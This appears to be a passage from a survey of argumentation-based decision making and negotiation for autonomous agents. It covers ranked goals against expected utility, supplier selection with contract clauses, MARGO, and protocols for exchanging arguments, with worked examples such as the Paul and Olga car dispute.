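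Kakas and Moraïtis (2003), in *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, allow the priorities themselves to change with the situation. Their example is an employee whose colleague asks for an object. The employee's theory has three levels:

- Decision rules: give the object to someone who requests it; keep it if you need it yourself.
- Role priorities: a superior's request is stronger than your own need; your own need is stronger than a request from a competing department.
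- Context priorities: if the object is for a common project, the priority for superiors prevails over the one about competing departments; if you need the object urgently, the reverse holds.

Suppose the colleague belongs to a competing department and the employee needs the object. The employee refuses, which is a sceptical conclusion. If the employee then learns that the colleague is a superior, the two role priorities conflict, and both giving and refusing are defensible. If the employee also learns that the object is for a common project, this resolves the conflict in favour of giving.

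Kakas and Moraïtis also let the agent search for missing information that would settle a dilemma. For example, an employee who would rather refuse can work out that refusal is justified if the colleague's department is a competitor, and then check whether the department is one. A house-buying agent built this way could rank quiet above a garden only when its principal works from home, whereas the numbers in the 2008 paper stay fixed. But someone has to write a priority for every situation that matters.

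### Comparison with expected utility

The standard rule for decisions with known probabilities is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

Ranked goals can agree with utilities when outcomes are certain. Suppose a buyer gives a garden and three rooms a utility of 2 each, quiet 5 and safety 10. Each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers for lower ranks, so adding them up never reverses a preference between two states. But these utilities describe only a buyer who would give up any number of lower goals for one higher goal. A buyer who would accept a slightly noisier street in return for a garden and a third room cannot express this by ranking quiet above the other two. Ranking all three equally also fails, because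 neither the quiet house nor the house with a garden and three rooms meets all the goals the other meets, so the two houses cannot be compared.

Probabilities sharpen the conflict. For the houses in the table, suppose that the airport has an even chance of being built and the house without approval has a 90% chance of being safe. If the ranks serve as utilities, the house near the airport is worth 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The house without approval is worth 7 for quiet, garden and rooms, plus 0.9 × 5 for safety, or 11.5 in total. It therefore has the higher expected utility, although the ranking rejects it.

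A defender can reply that the ranks are not utilities and that safety is worth far more than 5, but for any fixed utility of safety W, the house without approval becomes the better choice once it is likely enough to be safe. Here the house near the airport wins if W + 1.5 > 0.9W + 7, so W must exceed 55. If the house without approval is safe with a probability of 99.9%, W must exceed 5,500. The ranking method gives the same answer however small the risk, as long as the argument that the house is unsafe remains defensible. It therefore treats safety as infinitely more valuable than the other goals, which few buyers do, since most people accept small risks for modest benefits.

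The same happens with less serious matters. Suppose the house near the site is safe and has a garden and three rooms, and the chance of an airport is one in a million. The house's min-state still excludes quiet. A house that is safe and certain to be quiet, but has neither a garden nor enough rooms, would be chosen over it. The designer could remove the airport assumption when its probability is negligible, but would have to estimate that probability and set a cut-off.

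### What defenders say

The main defence of this approach is that people often lack the numbers that other methods need. Toni presents argument-based decision making as an option for problems that are hard to express with decision tables, utility functions and probabilities. Matt and colleagues make a related point about the buyer's effort. The industrial methods they compare with theirs require a buyer to judge the importance of every feature and grade its benefits numerically. In their own method, the buyer describes the options and at most assigns weights to a few final goals, while rules supplied by experts connect features to goals. Their largest test, on choosing satellite images of an oil spill, had five satellites, 57 rules and only three goals.

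This is a better argument for avoiding probabilities than for ranking goals. A buyer who ranks safety above everything else has to claim that no improvement elsewhere could make up for any risk to safety, which is a stronger claim than a rough estimate of W. A buyer who is unsure of the numbers could also check whether the choice changes across a range of them. In the example, the house without approval is the better choice for every W up to 55, so the buyer would only need to decide whether safety is worth more than that.

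The other defence is that arguments make choices easier to explain. Amgoud and Prade (2006) argue in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* that decision theory compresses the whole decision process into one formula, so an end user cannot see why an alternative is good. They instead build arguments for and against each option, assess their strength and compare the options in pairs. Matt and colleagues add that a seller that learns why a rival's product dominates can change its own.

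A program can list the terms of a sum, so the claim of impossibility goes too far. But an argument has the advantage that the user can challenge a particular step. If the agent says it rejected the house without approval because it may be unsafe, the user can reply that the certificate arrived yesterday, and the agent can add this fact and decide again. This only works if the explanation reports the reasoning that produced the choice. *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) distinguishes using arguments to select an alternative from using them to justify one already adopted. In ABA, the same derivation can do both.

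A method that avoids numbers must still specify how reasons combine. In *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues discuss a doctor choosing a drug by efficacy, side effects, cost and a few other known factors. A program can order the drugs by counting the pros of each and subtracting the cons. Two minor advantages can then outweigh one major one, which cannot happen when goals are ranked. For open-ended problems such as economic policy, Girle and colleagues say there is no known limit to the considerations that might matter. They recommend that programs support decisions rather than make them, and show their reasoning so that the user can question or change it.

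### Letting lower goals add up

Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, drop the rule that a higher-ranked goal always wins, but still use ABA. They start with three strengths of dominance. A strongly dominant option meets all the goals. A dominant option meets every goal that any option meets. An option is weakly dominant if no other option meets all the same goals and more.

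Fan and Toni show that strong dominance corresponds to the conjunctive method, which rejects any option that falls below a minimum on any criterion. In an example from a textbook by Yoon and Hwang, a graduate school rejects the applicant with the highest score on the GRE, an admissions test, because the applicant's grade average of 2.8 is below the minimum of 3.0. Fan and Toni also show that weak dominance corresponds to Pareto efficiency among the buyer's own goals.

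When several options are weakly dominant, Fan and Toni choose among them by letting the principal state preferences over sets of goals as well as single goals. In their example, one option meets g2, g4 and g5, and another meets g2 and g3. The principal prefers g3 to either g4 or g5 alone, but prefers g4 and g5 together to g3, so the first option wins. Under the ordering of Dung and colleagues, with g3 ranked above g4 and g5, the second option would win because g3 would be the highest-ranked goal that only one of the options meets.

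The extra freedom requires effort, because five goals can form 32 sets, including the empty one, and each further goal doubles the number. The principal does not have to rank them all, and the example ranks only six. Sets left out of the ranking cannot affect the choice directly.

Each choice comes with two kinds of explanation. A lean explanation lists the goals that decided the choice, for example that the winning option meets g4 and g5 together and its rival does not. An argumentative explanation shows the dispute between proponent and opponent. Fan and Toni fix the decision criterion first and then build an ABA framework whose admissible arguments correspond to the options that satisfy it. Argumentation is therefore used to both compute and explain a choice, and the principal can change the criterion and still get explanations.

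Other papers relax different assumptions of the house-buying method. Hung's *Probabilistic Argumentation for Decision Making* presents a programming toolbox for a probabilistic version of ABA, which can distinguish a likely airport from an unlikely one. *Dialogical Two-Agent Decision Making with Assumption-based Argumentation*, by Fan, Toni and colleagues, extends the method to two agents who have different goals and information about the options and who reach a joint decision through dialogue.

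## Selecting a supplier and writing its contract clauses

A firm that buys from a supplier can ask it to remove a doubt by guaranteeing the point in the contract, whereas the house buyer in the last section could only weigh its doubts. *Argumentation-based agents for eProcurement* (Matt, Toni and colleagues, 2008) builds this option into an agent's reasoning. Its case, from ARGUGRID, the European project on agents that argue, is a firm that wants an electronic system for ordering goods. According to *Argumentative agents for online deal-making*, the researchers envisaged an agent here with a procurement expert's knowledge, so that the buyer would not need to pay a consultant.

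Morge, McGinnis and colleagues (2013), in *Argumentative Agents for Service-Oriented Computing*, divide such a purchase into six steps. The buyer looks for suppliers, gathers information about them, draws up a short list, asks for quotes, chooses one supplier and negotiates the terms. If the negotiation fails, the buyer returns to the fifth step and chooses again. Matt and colleagues' agent carries out the fifth step and prepares for the sixth.

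### From features to benefits

The agent compares fictitious offers from four short-listed suppliers. Eleven features describe each offer, and the buyer cares about three benefits, one of which concerns cost. An expert supplies rules that use an offer's features to grade it on each benefit, for example as fair, average or high, so the buyer does not need to know why a particular feature matters.

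Toni (2008), in *Argumentative KGP agents for service composition*, gives a simplified version of such rules. An ordering system reduces purchasing costs if its program has one of two pairs of features:

- a self-service supplier catalogue and a flat cost for at least three years;
- support for requests outside the catalogue and for several ways of categorising products.

In Toni's example, a software house called kappa promises the flat cost, but another source reports that kappa has defaulted on similar arrangements. The agent therefore has reason both to believe and to doubt the promise.

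### Three kinds of argument

Matt and colleagues' agent uses three kinds of argument to compare suppliers:

- **Exclusion:** do not choose this supplier, because a rival is already chosen.
- **Comparison:** do not choose this supplier, because a rival's offer gives a benefit that this one lacks.
- **Guarantee:** this supplier can give the benefit, under a certain contract clause.

A comparison rests on the assumption that the supplier under attack cannot provide the benefit. Toni puts the buyer's position as "I am not sure" that it does. A guarantee attacks this assumption by deriving the benefit, and it may rely on its own assumption that the contract contains the clause.

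As with the dominant options of the last section, a supplier is admissible exactly when no rival beats it on any benefit. The only answer to the objection that a rival offers some benefit is to show that the supplier offers it too, which here may be under a contract clause. If the objection is that choosing a rival rules out the supplier, the answer is that choosing the supplier also rules out the rival.

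This result depends on the designer writing comparisons that do not assume the buyer has chosen the rival. If a comparison did assume this, the supplier could answer it with an exclusion, without providing the benefit, and even the worst supplier would be admissible. The later framework for dominant decisions by Matt and colleagues does let comparisons make this assumption, but it has no exclusions, so the problem does not arise.

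### How a doubt becomes a clause

Toni's rules are enough to work through a small example of the method. Suppose kappa competes with a second supplier, abc, and the buyer wants lower purchasing costs and a system ready within a month. The one-month deadline and the entries for abc are added here for illustration.

| Feature | kappa | abc |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service catalogue | yes | no |
| Flat cost for three years | uncertain | no |
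| Requests outside the catalogue | no | yes |
| Several product categorisations | no | yes |
| Ready within a month | yes | no |

Without a clause, neither supplier is best. The buyer knows that abc reduces costs but is slow, and that kappa is quick but may not reduce costs. The agent now lets "kappa's cost stays flat for three years" serve as an assumption, whose contrary is that kappa refuses to sign such a clause. The dispute over kappa has four steps:

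1. The proponent proposes kappa.
2. The opponent objects that abc reduces costs and that kappa has not been shown to do so.
3. The proponent replies that kappa has a self-service catalogue and, by assumption, a flat cost for three years, so it reduces costs too.
4. The opponent proposes abc instead, and the proponent answers that choosing kappa rules this out.

The proponent wins by relying on the assumptions that the buyer chooses kappa and that the cost stays flat. These assumptions outline a contract that names kappa as the supplier and includes a clause keeping the cost flat for three years. The same dispute over abc fails because abc certainly cannot deliver within a month, and no clause would change that.

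The pessimistic method of the last section would ignore a benefit that kappa might not deliver. Here the agent counts the benefit but records the condition that must hold for it to do so. Such a condition usually stays inside the agent's reasoning, but writing it as a contract clause passes it to the party that can make it true.

The agent should include only the clauses that the winning side used. A preferred extension is as large as possible, so it would also contain every other clause that has no argument against it. A supplier would probably charge for these extra guarantees, and the buyer would gain nothing from them.

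The method also requires the designer to separate features that an offer lacks from features it leaves open. If the agent could assume any feature, it could make every supplier look perfect.

### Supplier 3 and feature 6

In Matt and colleagues' case, supplier 3 is in the same position as kappa, because it is the best of the four only if the contract guarantees feature 6. This clause raises its cost benefit from fair to average. Otherwise, at least one rival does better on cost, and the comparison based on that rival cannot be answered.

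Matt and colleagues report that supplier 3, with the clause, has the grades average, high and average on the three benefits, but the tables in their paper seem to give average, high and high. The choice of supplier 3 still stands, because a higher grade gives its rivals no new objection. The difference does affect the explanation, because a buyer who reads the reported grades would think less of supplier 3's offer than the expert's rules imply.

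The program took a few minutes to find its answer, which is short compared with the weeks a firm may spend on such a purchase but long for a comparison of four offers. The agent can avoid part of the search when a guaranteed feature can only improve a supplier's grades. It first tests each supplier with all its open features guaranteed. If the supplier is still not the best, no set of clauses can make it so. Otherwise, the agent removes the clauses one at a time and restores any that the supplier needs to stay the best. With eleven open features, this takes at most twelve tests per supplier, compared with 2,048 to test every possible set of clauses.

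### What a clause cannot do

If kappa has defaulted before, it may sign a clause and default again. The clause gives the buyer a claim against kappa, and the value of that claim depends on the penalty, the courts and whether kappa can pay. Morge and colleagues also have agents produce contracts, but they explicitly leave out enforcement, sanctions and penalties.

A designer could handle an unreliable supplier by adding a rule that a record of broken agreements defeats the assumption behind the clause. The agent would then accept kappa's guarantee only if it could answer the report of earlier defaults. One possible answer, which Toni mentions, is evidence that the report's source is unreliable.

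The buyer must also use the clause after signing it. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a car manufacturer with thousands of supplier contracts, some of which specified price reductions that its procurement staff had not followed up. It reports that language models found these terms and that this saved millions of dollars. An agent that writes clauses therefore solves only part of the problem, although it could store the reason for each clause with the contract, which would help staff see why the clause matters.

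### What the buyer and its experts must supply

The method's biggest drawback is the work of preparing its inputs. For four suppliers and eleven features, someone has to fill in 44 entries, and experts have to write the rules that turn features into grades. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence on domain-specific information and "extensive feature engineering" as a traditional limit of computational argumentation. They propose combining argumentation with language models, which can process unstructured text.

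A language model could fill in the feature table from the suppliers' written offers. Marking a missing feature as present would be the more harmful error, because the agent would then not ask for a guarantee and the buyer would lose the protection the method was meant to provide. Marking an uncertain feature as open usually leads, at worst, to an unnecessary clause. A cautious designer would therefore have the model mark a feature as open unless the offer clearly states it.

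There may also be no best supplier. If only abc reduced costs and only kappa delivered quickly, and no clause were available to either, neither would be admissible. Later work addressed this problem with the degrees of admissibility and weakly dominant options described in the last section. There may instead be several best suppliers, if each can match the others by signing enough clauses. The buyer then has no argument for preferring one, although it might reasonably choose the supplier that needs the fewest guarantees.

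Finally, Matt and colleagues' agent does not bargain. It works out which clause it needs, but not whether the supplier would sign it or at what price. If supplier 3 raised its price to guarantee feature 6, its cost benefit might fall back to fair and the argument for choosing it would fail. The selected contract is therefore a proposal to take into a negotiation.

### The same purchase with MARGO

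MARGO, the decision engine in ARGUGRID's agents, handles the purchase of an ordering system differently and also covers the bargaining. In Morge and colleagues' version, the ordering system consists of a computer system and an internet connection from different suppliers. An agent called Al offers the buyer the complete system and has to obtain the connection from someone else. If Al succeeds, it has one contract with the buyer and another with the supplier of the connection.

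Al's user describes the decision in a diagram that connects the main goal to smaller ones, such as cost and quality, and ranks them. The buyer would prefer a connection that is both cheap and good, but will accept one that is only cheap. Before Al knows any specific offers, it can argue that it will reach its goal if the price is low. This supposition works much like the assumption behind a clause, but Al uses it to search among the available services, whereas in Matt and colleagues' case the assumption becomes a term in one supplier's contract.

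Al also evaluates the suppliers. Its rules favour a firm with a turnover above €2 million, more than 50 installations and good testimonials. A supplier called Bob meets the first two conditions. For the third, Al asks another agent, Alice, who rates Bob highly. Al asks why, and Alice cites ten earlier collaborations with high satisfaction. The example does not consider that Alice, who is competing with Al for the buyer's order, might gain from giving bad advice.

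Bob can provide four kinds of connection:

| Service | Price | Warranty | Role in the negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | low | high | Al's first proposal |
| d | high | low | Bob's first proposal |
| e | low | low | the agreed contract |
| f | high | high | never proposed |

After the two opening proposals, Bob asks Al for its reason, which is cost. Bob then skips service f, which would not have suited Al, and offers service e, which Al accepts. The contract provides a connection for about 10 euros a month with two hours of assistance a day. Al had wanted assistance around the clock, and Bob had wanted 40 euros.

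In this run, the reason kept Bob from making an offer that Al would have refused. In the earlier demonstration with offers alone, the agents settled on a high price and a high warranty. The different results do not show that giving reasons wins better terms, because the designers chose each agent's priorities.

MARGO relaxes lower-ranked goals when it cannot meet them all, so it can recommend an option even when no supplier is best on everything. It also uses the credulous standard, so Al can act on an unconfirmed supposition about a price and rely on the later exchange with Bob to settle the point.

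### A doubt that no supplier can remove

Argugrid's leaflet lists a second procurement case, choosing the type of electronic auction a buyer should use. MARGO's developers built a tool for first deciding whether an auction suits the purchase at all. It follows a free spreadsheet from the UK's Office of Government Commerce, but according to MARGO Project's *Documentation for MARGO* (2008), the tool lets users leave questions unanswered, while the spreadsheet does not.

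Morge demonstrates the tool on a large organisation that wants a fleet management system for 2,500 cars and trucks. The consultant, cosmoONE, has no information about the competition among suppliers. The tool still recommends against an auction and draws its argument, that the specification is not accurate enough. The reason is sensible, since suppliers can hardly compete on price without knowing exactly what they must deliver.

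When information about competition is missing, the tool can assume that enough other suppliers will bid. It cannot turn this assumption into a clause, because nobody can guarantee it the way a supplier can guarantee a flat cost. The clause method therefore works only for doubts that the other party to the contract can settle. For the rest, the buyer has to collect more information or accept the risk.

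### Procurement agents in use today

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart has deployed language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such systems still operate under explicit controls, including approval rules, databases for checking costs and human sign-off.

The experiment in the same paper deliberately left these safeguards out. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Checking whether a contract serves the buyer's goals, as was done to select supplier 3, could therefore be useful alongside weaker models, though it would catch only the mistakes its rules describe.

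## Rules for exchanging arguments during a negotiation

The agent that chose supplier 3 for the ordering system has identified the guarantee it needs, but the supplier still has to agree to it. Two programs from different designers can discuss this only if they share a set of messages and a protocol, the rules for who may send which message and when. According to the survey by Rahwan and colleagues, a protocol may also settle matters such as who may join, when a party may leave, which proposals are valid and what each message commits its sender to.

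Many protocols record these commitments in a public commitment store. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the idea in 1970 for debates about beliefs, and stressed that an entry need not match what the speaker believes. This suits software because nobody can inspect the beliefs of another firm's agent, but anyone with a log of the messages can check whether the agent has contradicted itself.

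### What an agent may say

The eleven moves below come from van Veenen and Prakken's *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*. The first six are for bargaining and the other five for arguing.

| Move | Change in the sender's commitments | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Request an offer | none | offer, withdraw |
| Offer | none unless the other side accepts | accept, reject, different offer, withdraw |
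| Accept | the deal binds both sides | none, the negotiation ends |
| Reject | none | different offer, ask why, withdraw |
| Ask why | none | claim that the deal is unacceptable, withdraw |
| Withdraw | none | none, the negotiation ends |
| Claim | adds the claim | challenge, concede |
| Challenge | none | give a reason, retract |
| Give a reason | adds its premises and its conclusion | challenge a premise, give a counter-argument, concede a premise or the conclusion |
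| Concede | adds the conceded statement | none |
| Retract | removes the statement | none |

In some protocols, the permitted replies depend only on earlier messages, while others tie them to an agent's private state, for example by requiring an agent to refuse a request for something it does not have. An outside regulator can hardly enforce such a rule, because it cannot see what the agent has.

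Standard languages for software agents cover only part of the table. FIPA ACL, the best known, has 22 message types, but according to the survey it has none for criticising a proposal or asking for an argument to support a claim.

### What an argument can be about

The table does not restrict the content of a reason. The simplest reasons state facts about the item, for example that a car has airbags. Both sides can in principle check such a statement, and a buyer who finds it false should stop relying on it.

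Reasons about interests work differently, because a goal cannot be false. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) describes a buyer who asks for a station wagon at $10,000. The seller refuses the price and asks what the wagon is for. The buyer wants a big car, and the seller replies that modern sedans are big too. The buyer then proposes a sedan at $10,000, and the seller accepts. They reach a deal without either side giving way on price, because the buyer wanted the wagon only as a means to having a big car.

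In the model behind this example, a goal has several kinds of support, and the other side can attack each of them. Suppose an academic wants to go to Sydney because there is a conference there, plans to buy a ticket and book a room, and hopes to present a paper. A colleague could object in at least five ways:

- **The belief:** the organisers have cancelled the conference.
- **The link from belief to goal:** a conference does not justify the trip unless it has accepted your paper.
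- **The plan:** there is no money for the ticket.
- **The higher goal:** you could present the paper in Perth for less.
- **A conflict:** the ticket would use up the money for something else you want.

Only an objection to a belief starts an ordinary dispute about what is true. Suggesting Perth may change the academic's destination without changing any of the academic's beliefs. Some goals have no underlying reasons to attack. For example, a buyer who wants a green car as a matter of taste can keep wanting one whatever the seller says.

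An appeal to a norm relies on a role or an earlier promise. For example, a head of department can refuse to count a conference as a reason for travel, and the academic has to accept this because of the head's position. Rahwan and colleagues include roles in their model but leave them out of their worked dialogues, because treating them properly would first require an account of power and rights. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik's negotiating program handles one simple case, giving an appeal to a past promise a weight of 1 if the program believes it made the promise and 0 otherwise.

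Threats and promises change what will happen to the listener. A manager who needs a project finished early might promise the staff a raise or threaten to fire them. Kraus and colleagues write a promise as a request with a conditional of the form "if you do this, I will do that." According to the survey, the same message becomes a threat if the listener would dislike what the speaker offers to do. Later designers therefore introduced separate messages for promising and threatening.

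### How a false belief spoils a deal

Researchers expect most of the benefit of these moves to come from correcting mistakes. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney give a numerical example in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*. A buyer values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and paying $10,000 lowers his utility by 10. He believes that a Volvo is safe but has expensive parts, and that a Toyota has cheap parts but is not safe, when in fact the Toyota is also safe.

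| Car, at $10,000 | Value the buyer expects | Value the buyer would get |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Toyota | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 + 18 − 10 = 20 |

If the agents can exchange only offers, the buyer bargains for the Volvo. Even if he gets it on the best terms available, he ends up 12 worse off than with the Toyota. The same mistake can prevent a deal. Suppose the seller has only the Toyota and wants $15,000 for it. The buyer expects a value of 12 − 15 = −3 and turns down a car that would have been worth 15 to him.

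In the example, the buyer switches to the Toyota after the seller tells him that Toyotas do as well as Volvos in safety tests. He then asks about a Honda, which he could not rate because he knew nothing about it. He learns that it is safe, has cheap parts and costs $8,000, and he rates it 22. The seller would rather clear her old stock of Toyotas, so she mentions a new $3,000 tax cut for locally built cars. This raises his rating of the Toyota to 23, and he goes back to it.

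The buyer changed his preferred car three times, but he valued safety at 18 and cheap parts at 12 throughout. The arguments changed only his beliefs about what each purchase would bring. Rahwan and colleagues distinguish four such changes, three of which occur in the car example. An agent can come to believe that a deal has a different result, that the world is in a different state, or that a deal whose result was unknown has a particular result. In the fourth, an agent discovers that it does not know what a plan leads to, as when a traveller finds out that booking a ticket is not enough to get to Sydney.

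They also prove that arguing can leave agents worse off, if it moves their ranking of the deals further from the correct one. They list poor reasoning, lack of time and deception among the possible causes, but a single true statement can be enough. Suppose both cars are safe and have cheap parts, and the Volvo costs $10,000 and the Toyota $12,000. The buyer, however, believes that the Volvo has expensive parts and that the Toyota is unsafe. He expects 8 from the Volvo and 0 from the Toyota, so he would choose the Volvo and actually get 20. If the seller corrects only the second mistake, by telling him that the Toyota is safe, he expects 18 from it, buys it and gets 18, which is 2 less than he would have got from the Volvo.

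### Arguing about a rejection

Van Veenen and Prakken's protocol is for cases where one side rejects an offer for a reason that may be wrong. In their example, Paul wants to buy a car from Olga and asks about make and price. Olga offers a Peugeot for 10,000, and Paul rejects it. If they could exchange only offers, Olga would try a Renault for 8,000 with a stereo, Paul would reject that too, and they would agree on an Audi for 10,000. Instead, Olga asks Paul why he rejected the Peugeot. Her question is the fourth message, and the table shows the exchange from there. The last column shows whether Paul's objection to the Peugeot stands, meaning he has an answer to every attack on it so far.

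| Step | What happens | Change in Paul's commitments | Does the objection stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Olga asks why Paul rejected the offer | none | not yet stated |
| 5 | Paul claims that a Peugeot for 10,000 is unacceptable | adds the claim | yes |
| 6 | Olga challenges the claim | none | no |
| 7 | Paul argues that Peugeots are French and that he does not want a French car | adds both premises | yes |
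| 8 | Olga challenges "no French car" | none | no |
| 9 | Paul argues that French cars are unsafe and that having an unsafe car is usually bad | adds both premises | yes |
| 10 | Olga challenges "French cars are unsafe" | none | no |
| 11 | Paul argues that the magazine *mycar* says so and is an expert on cars | adds both premises | yes |
| 12 | Olga argues that *mycar* is German and that German magazines are usually biased against French cars | none | no |
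| 13, 14 | Paul concedes both of these premises | adds them | no |
| 15 | Paul argues that *mycar* has a very high reputation and that such magazines are usually not biased | adds both premises and "*mycar* is not biased" | yes |
| 16 | Olga challenges the reputation | none | no |
| 17 | Paul retracts "no French car" | removes it | no |
| 18 | Paul retracts his claim about the Peugeot | removes it | no, the dispute is over |

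Two rules keep the dispute on its subject. A reply must bear on whether the objection stands, and the turn passes to the other side as soon as a message changes whether it stands. At step 16, Paul could open a new line of argument, such as another reason to think that French cars are unsafe, but he has none, so he retracts.

An agent may retract a statement only if the statement no longer follows from its other commitments. Until step 17, Paul is committed to the statements that Peugeots are French and that he does not want a French car. His objection to the Peugeot follows from these, so he has to retract the second statement before he can retract the objection.

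Neither side may make a bargaining move while any arguing move is possible, so the dispute has to finish first. After that, no offer may contradict what either side is still committed to. If Olga had conceded at step 8, Paul would still have been committed to "no French car", and she could not have offered the Renault. Since Paul retracted that claim, she can offer any French car, including the Peugeot at a lower price. She cannot repeat the original offer, because no offer may occur twice.

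Paul lost the dispute because he could not immediately support his claim about a magazine's reputation. Olga never argued that French cars are safe. Paul never retracted his statement that they are unsafe, so it is still among his commitments. That commitment does not block an offer of a Renault, because he said only that having an unsafe car is *usually* bad. He could therefore buy a car that he has called unsafe. The protocol removes objections that a party cannot defend, even though some of them may be correct.

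Van Veenen and Prakken prove that giving reasons never increases the maximum number of bargaining moves before a given agreement, and sometimes reduces it. Their proof does not count the moves spent arguing. With offers alone, Paul and Olga reach a deal in seven messages. With arguments, they need ten if Olga concedes at step 8 and offers the Audi next. Giving the reason would save messages only if Olga would otherwise have offered at least four French cars before the Audi. But messages between programs use few resources, so a better deal may matter more than a shorter exchange.

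The rules and the example also differ on who speaks after step 18. Under the rules, a party that loses the dispute over its own rejection has to make a counter-offer or withdraw, so it is Paul's turn, but in the example Olga moves next. Anyone who implements the protocol has to choose which to follow.

### A ranking of offers that changes

Van Veenen and Prakken deliberately leave out what goes on inside the agents. *A General Framework for Argumentation-Based Negotiation* (Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2008) describes how an incoming argument changes an agent's view of the offers.

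Each agent has a theory, which consists of the arguments it knows, the offers they support, the conflicts between them and its preferences among them. Argument A defeats argument B if A conflicts with B and the agent does not consider B at least as strong as A. Arguments for different offers always conflict, because the agents can agree on only one offer. Arguments about facts can attack arguments for offers, but not the reverse, which prevents wishful thinking. For example, Paul's wish for an Audi gives him no reason to believe that *mycar* is unbiased.

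The agent then works out which arguments hold in all, some or none of its extensions, and sorts the offers into four classes, from best to worst:

1. Acceptable: at least one supporting argument holds in every extension.
2. Negotiable: every supporting argument holds in some extensions but not in others.
3. Non-supported: the offer fits none of the other classes, for example because no argument supports it.
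4. Rejected: every supporting argument fails in all extensions.

When the agent receives an argument, it adds that argument and any new ones it can now build to its theory, then sorts the offers again. It never deletes an argument, and its preferences among arguments stay fixed, so only the status of the arguments and offers changes.

Amgoud and colleagues illustrate this with abstract letters, but Paul and Olga's cars can be used instead. Suppose the choice is between the Audi and the Peugeot. Paul's argument for the Audi is that it is safer, according to *mycar*, and his argument for the Peugeot is that it has more room. He gives more weight to safety, so the Audi is acceptable to him and the Peugeot is rejected.

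1. Paul proposes the Audi.
2. Olga proposes the Peugeot.
3. Paul proposes the Audi again and gives the safety argument.
4. Olga replies that *mycar* is biased. Paul considers this argument stronger than his own, so it defeats the safety argument. The safety argument was the only obstacle to the argument about room, which therefore now holds. The Peugeot becomes acceptable and the Audi rejected.
5. Paul proposes the Peugeot. Both sides have now proposed the same car, and the dialogue ends in agreement.

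In this example, both agents rank the arguments the same way, but Olga knows one more argument than Paul. In a companion example, they know the same two arguments but rank them in opposite orders. Each rejects the other's favourite and sends an argument the other already has, so the negotiation fails. In this framework, arguing can settle disagreements caused by different information but not by different priorities.

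Because of the non-supported class, an extra argument in favour of an offer can lower its rank. Suppose an offer is negotiable because its only supporting argument holds in some extensions but not all. If the agent then receives a second supporting argument, too weak to hold in any extension, the offer fits neither the negotiable nor the rejected class and drops to non-supported. A designer could avoid this by calling an offer negotiable whenever at least one supporting argument holds in some extensions and none holds in all.

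The framework also assumes that both agents know the full list of possible offers from the beginning. Olga can change Paul's mind about a car on the list, but she cannot add one, whereas the seller in the station wagon example may have added the sedan. Amgoud and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption in later work.

An agent also has to choose which of its arguments to send. Paul's appeal to the magazine *mycar* persuades Olga only if she trusts it. Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2021) distinguish between agents that choose arguments from their own theories and agents that use a profile of the opponent.

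### Offers with conditions attached

In the framework of Amgoud and colleagues, a fact affects the negotiation by defeating an argument for an offer. Kakas and Moraitis (2006), in *Adaptive Agent Negotiation via Argumentation*, include facts and terms in the offer itself. They use the layered priorities from their earlier example of an employee and a colleague's request. Each agent attaches to its offer the conditions under which its rules support that offer.

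In one example, a seller prefers a high price. During the sales season only, its rules allow a low price for a regular customer who pays cash and either buys two items or accepts late delivery. In the high season, it prefers the high price more strongly.

1. The seller asks for the high price, on condition that the buyer pays in the normal way and is an ordinary customer.
2. The buyer agrees to normal payment but denies being an ordinary customer. It proposes the low price because the high one is too expensive for it.
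3. The seller asks for the high price in instalments.
4. The buyer refuses instalments and offers cash at the low price.
5. The seller has no further way to support the high price. It turns to the buyer's offer and looks for conditions under which it could accept the low price. It proposes the low price if the buyer is a regular customer and buys two.
6. The buyer confirms that it is a regular customer but refuses to buy two.
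7. The seller proposes the low price with late delivery, and the buyer accepts.

After each message, the receiver accepts or denies the attached conditions one by one, and the results go into a shared store that both agents use in their next round of reasoning. The negotiation began with price as the only issue, and the seller added the delivery date while searching for an acceptable condition. In the high season, the seller would have found no such condition and the talks would have failed, possibly without the buyer learning why.

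Step 5 begins what Kakas and Moraitis call the conciliation phase. The first agent to run out of new ways to support its own price has to consider the other side's price. An agent with more rules can therefore hold out longer, even if each of its reasons is weak. In the step-by-step concessions described in the next section, an agent instead gives way according to what the other side has conceded.

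The algorithm treats the two kinds of condition in the example alike. Late delivery is a term the buyer can grant, like the clauses in the ordering-system contract, whereas being a regular customer is a fact the buyer can only confirm or deny. The seller should check this fact against its own records, because the buyer has a reason to say yes.

### Ending and agreeing

Kakas and Moraitis prove that their negotiation always ends if both agents' theories are finite. Each time an agent reconsiders a price, it must find conditions it has not tried before, and a finite theory can produce only finitely many. Negotiations in the framework of Amgoud and colleagues are also guaranteed to end, because the sets of offers and arguments are finite and no agent may send the same message twice.

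Van Veenen and Prakken do not guarantee that a dispute will end. Olga could challenge every premise that Paul offers, and the dispute would go on for as long as he found new ones. They defend this because real negotiators learn things during a discussion by asking others or consulting databases. If every dispute ends and there are finitely many possible deals, the negotiation ends with an acceptance or a withdrawal. A designer who needs a firm limit could cap the number of challenges, but would then have to decide who wins when the cap is reached. If an unanswered challenge counts against the agent who was challenged, Olga could win by challenging Paul until he had no replies left.

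None of the three designs guarantees a deal. Kakas and Moraitis prove that when a deal does result, each agent's own rules sceptically support the agreed offer, given the conditions that both sides have accepted. The result depends on those conditions being true. If the buyer was never a regular customer, for example, the seller has accepted a price that it would have refused under its own rules.

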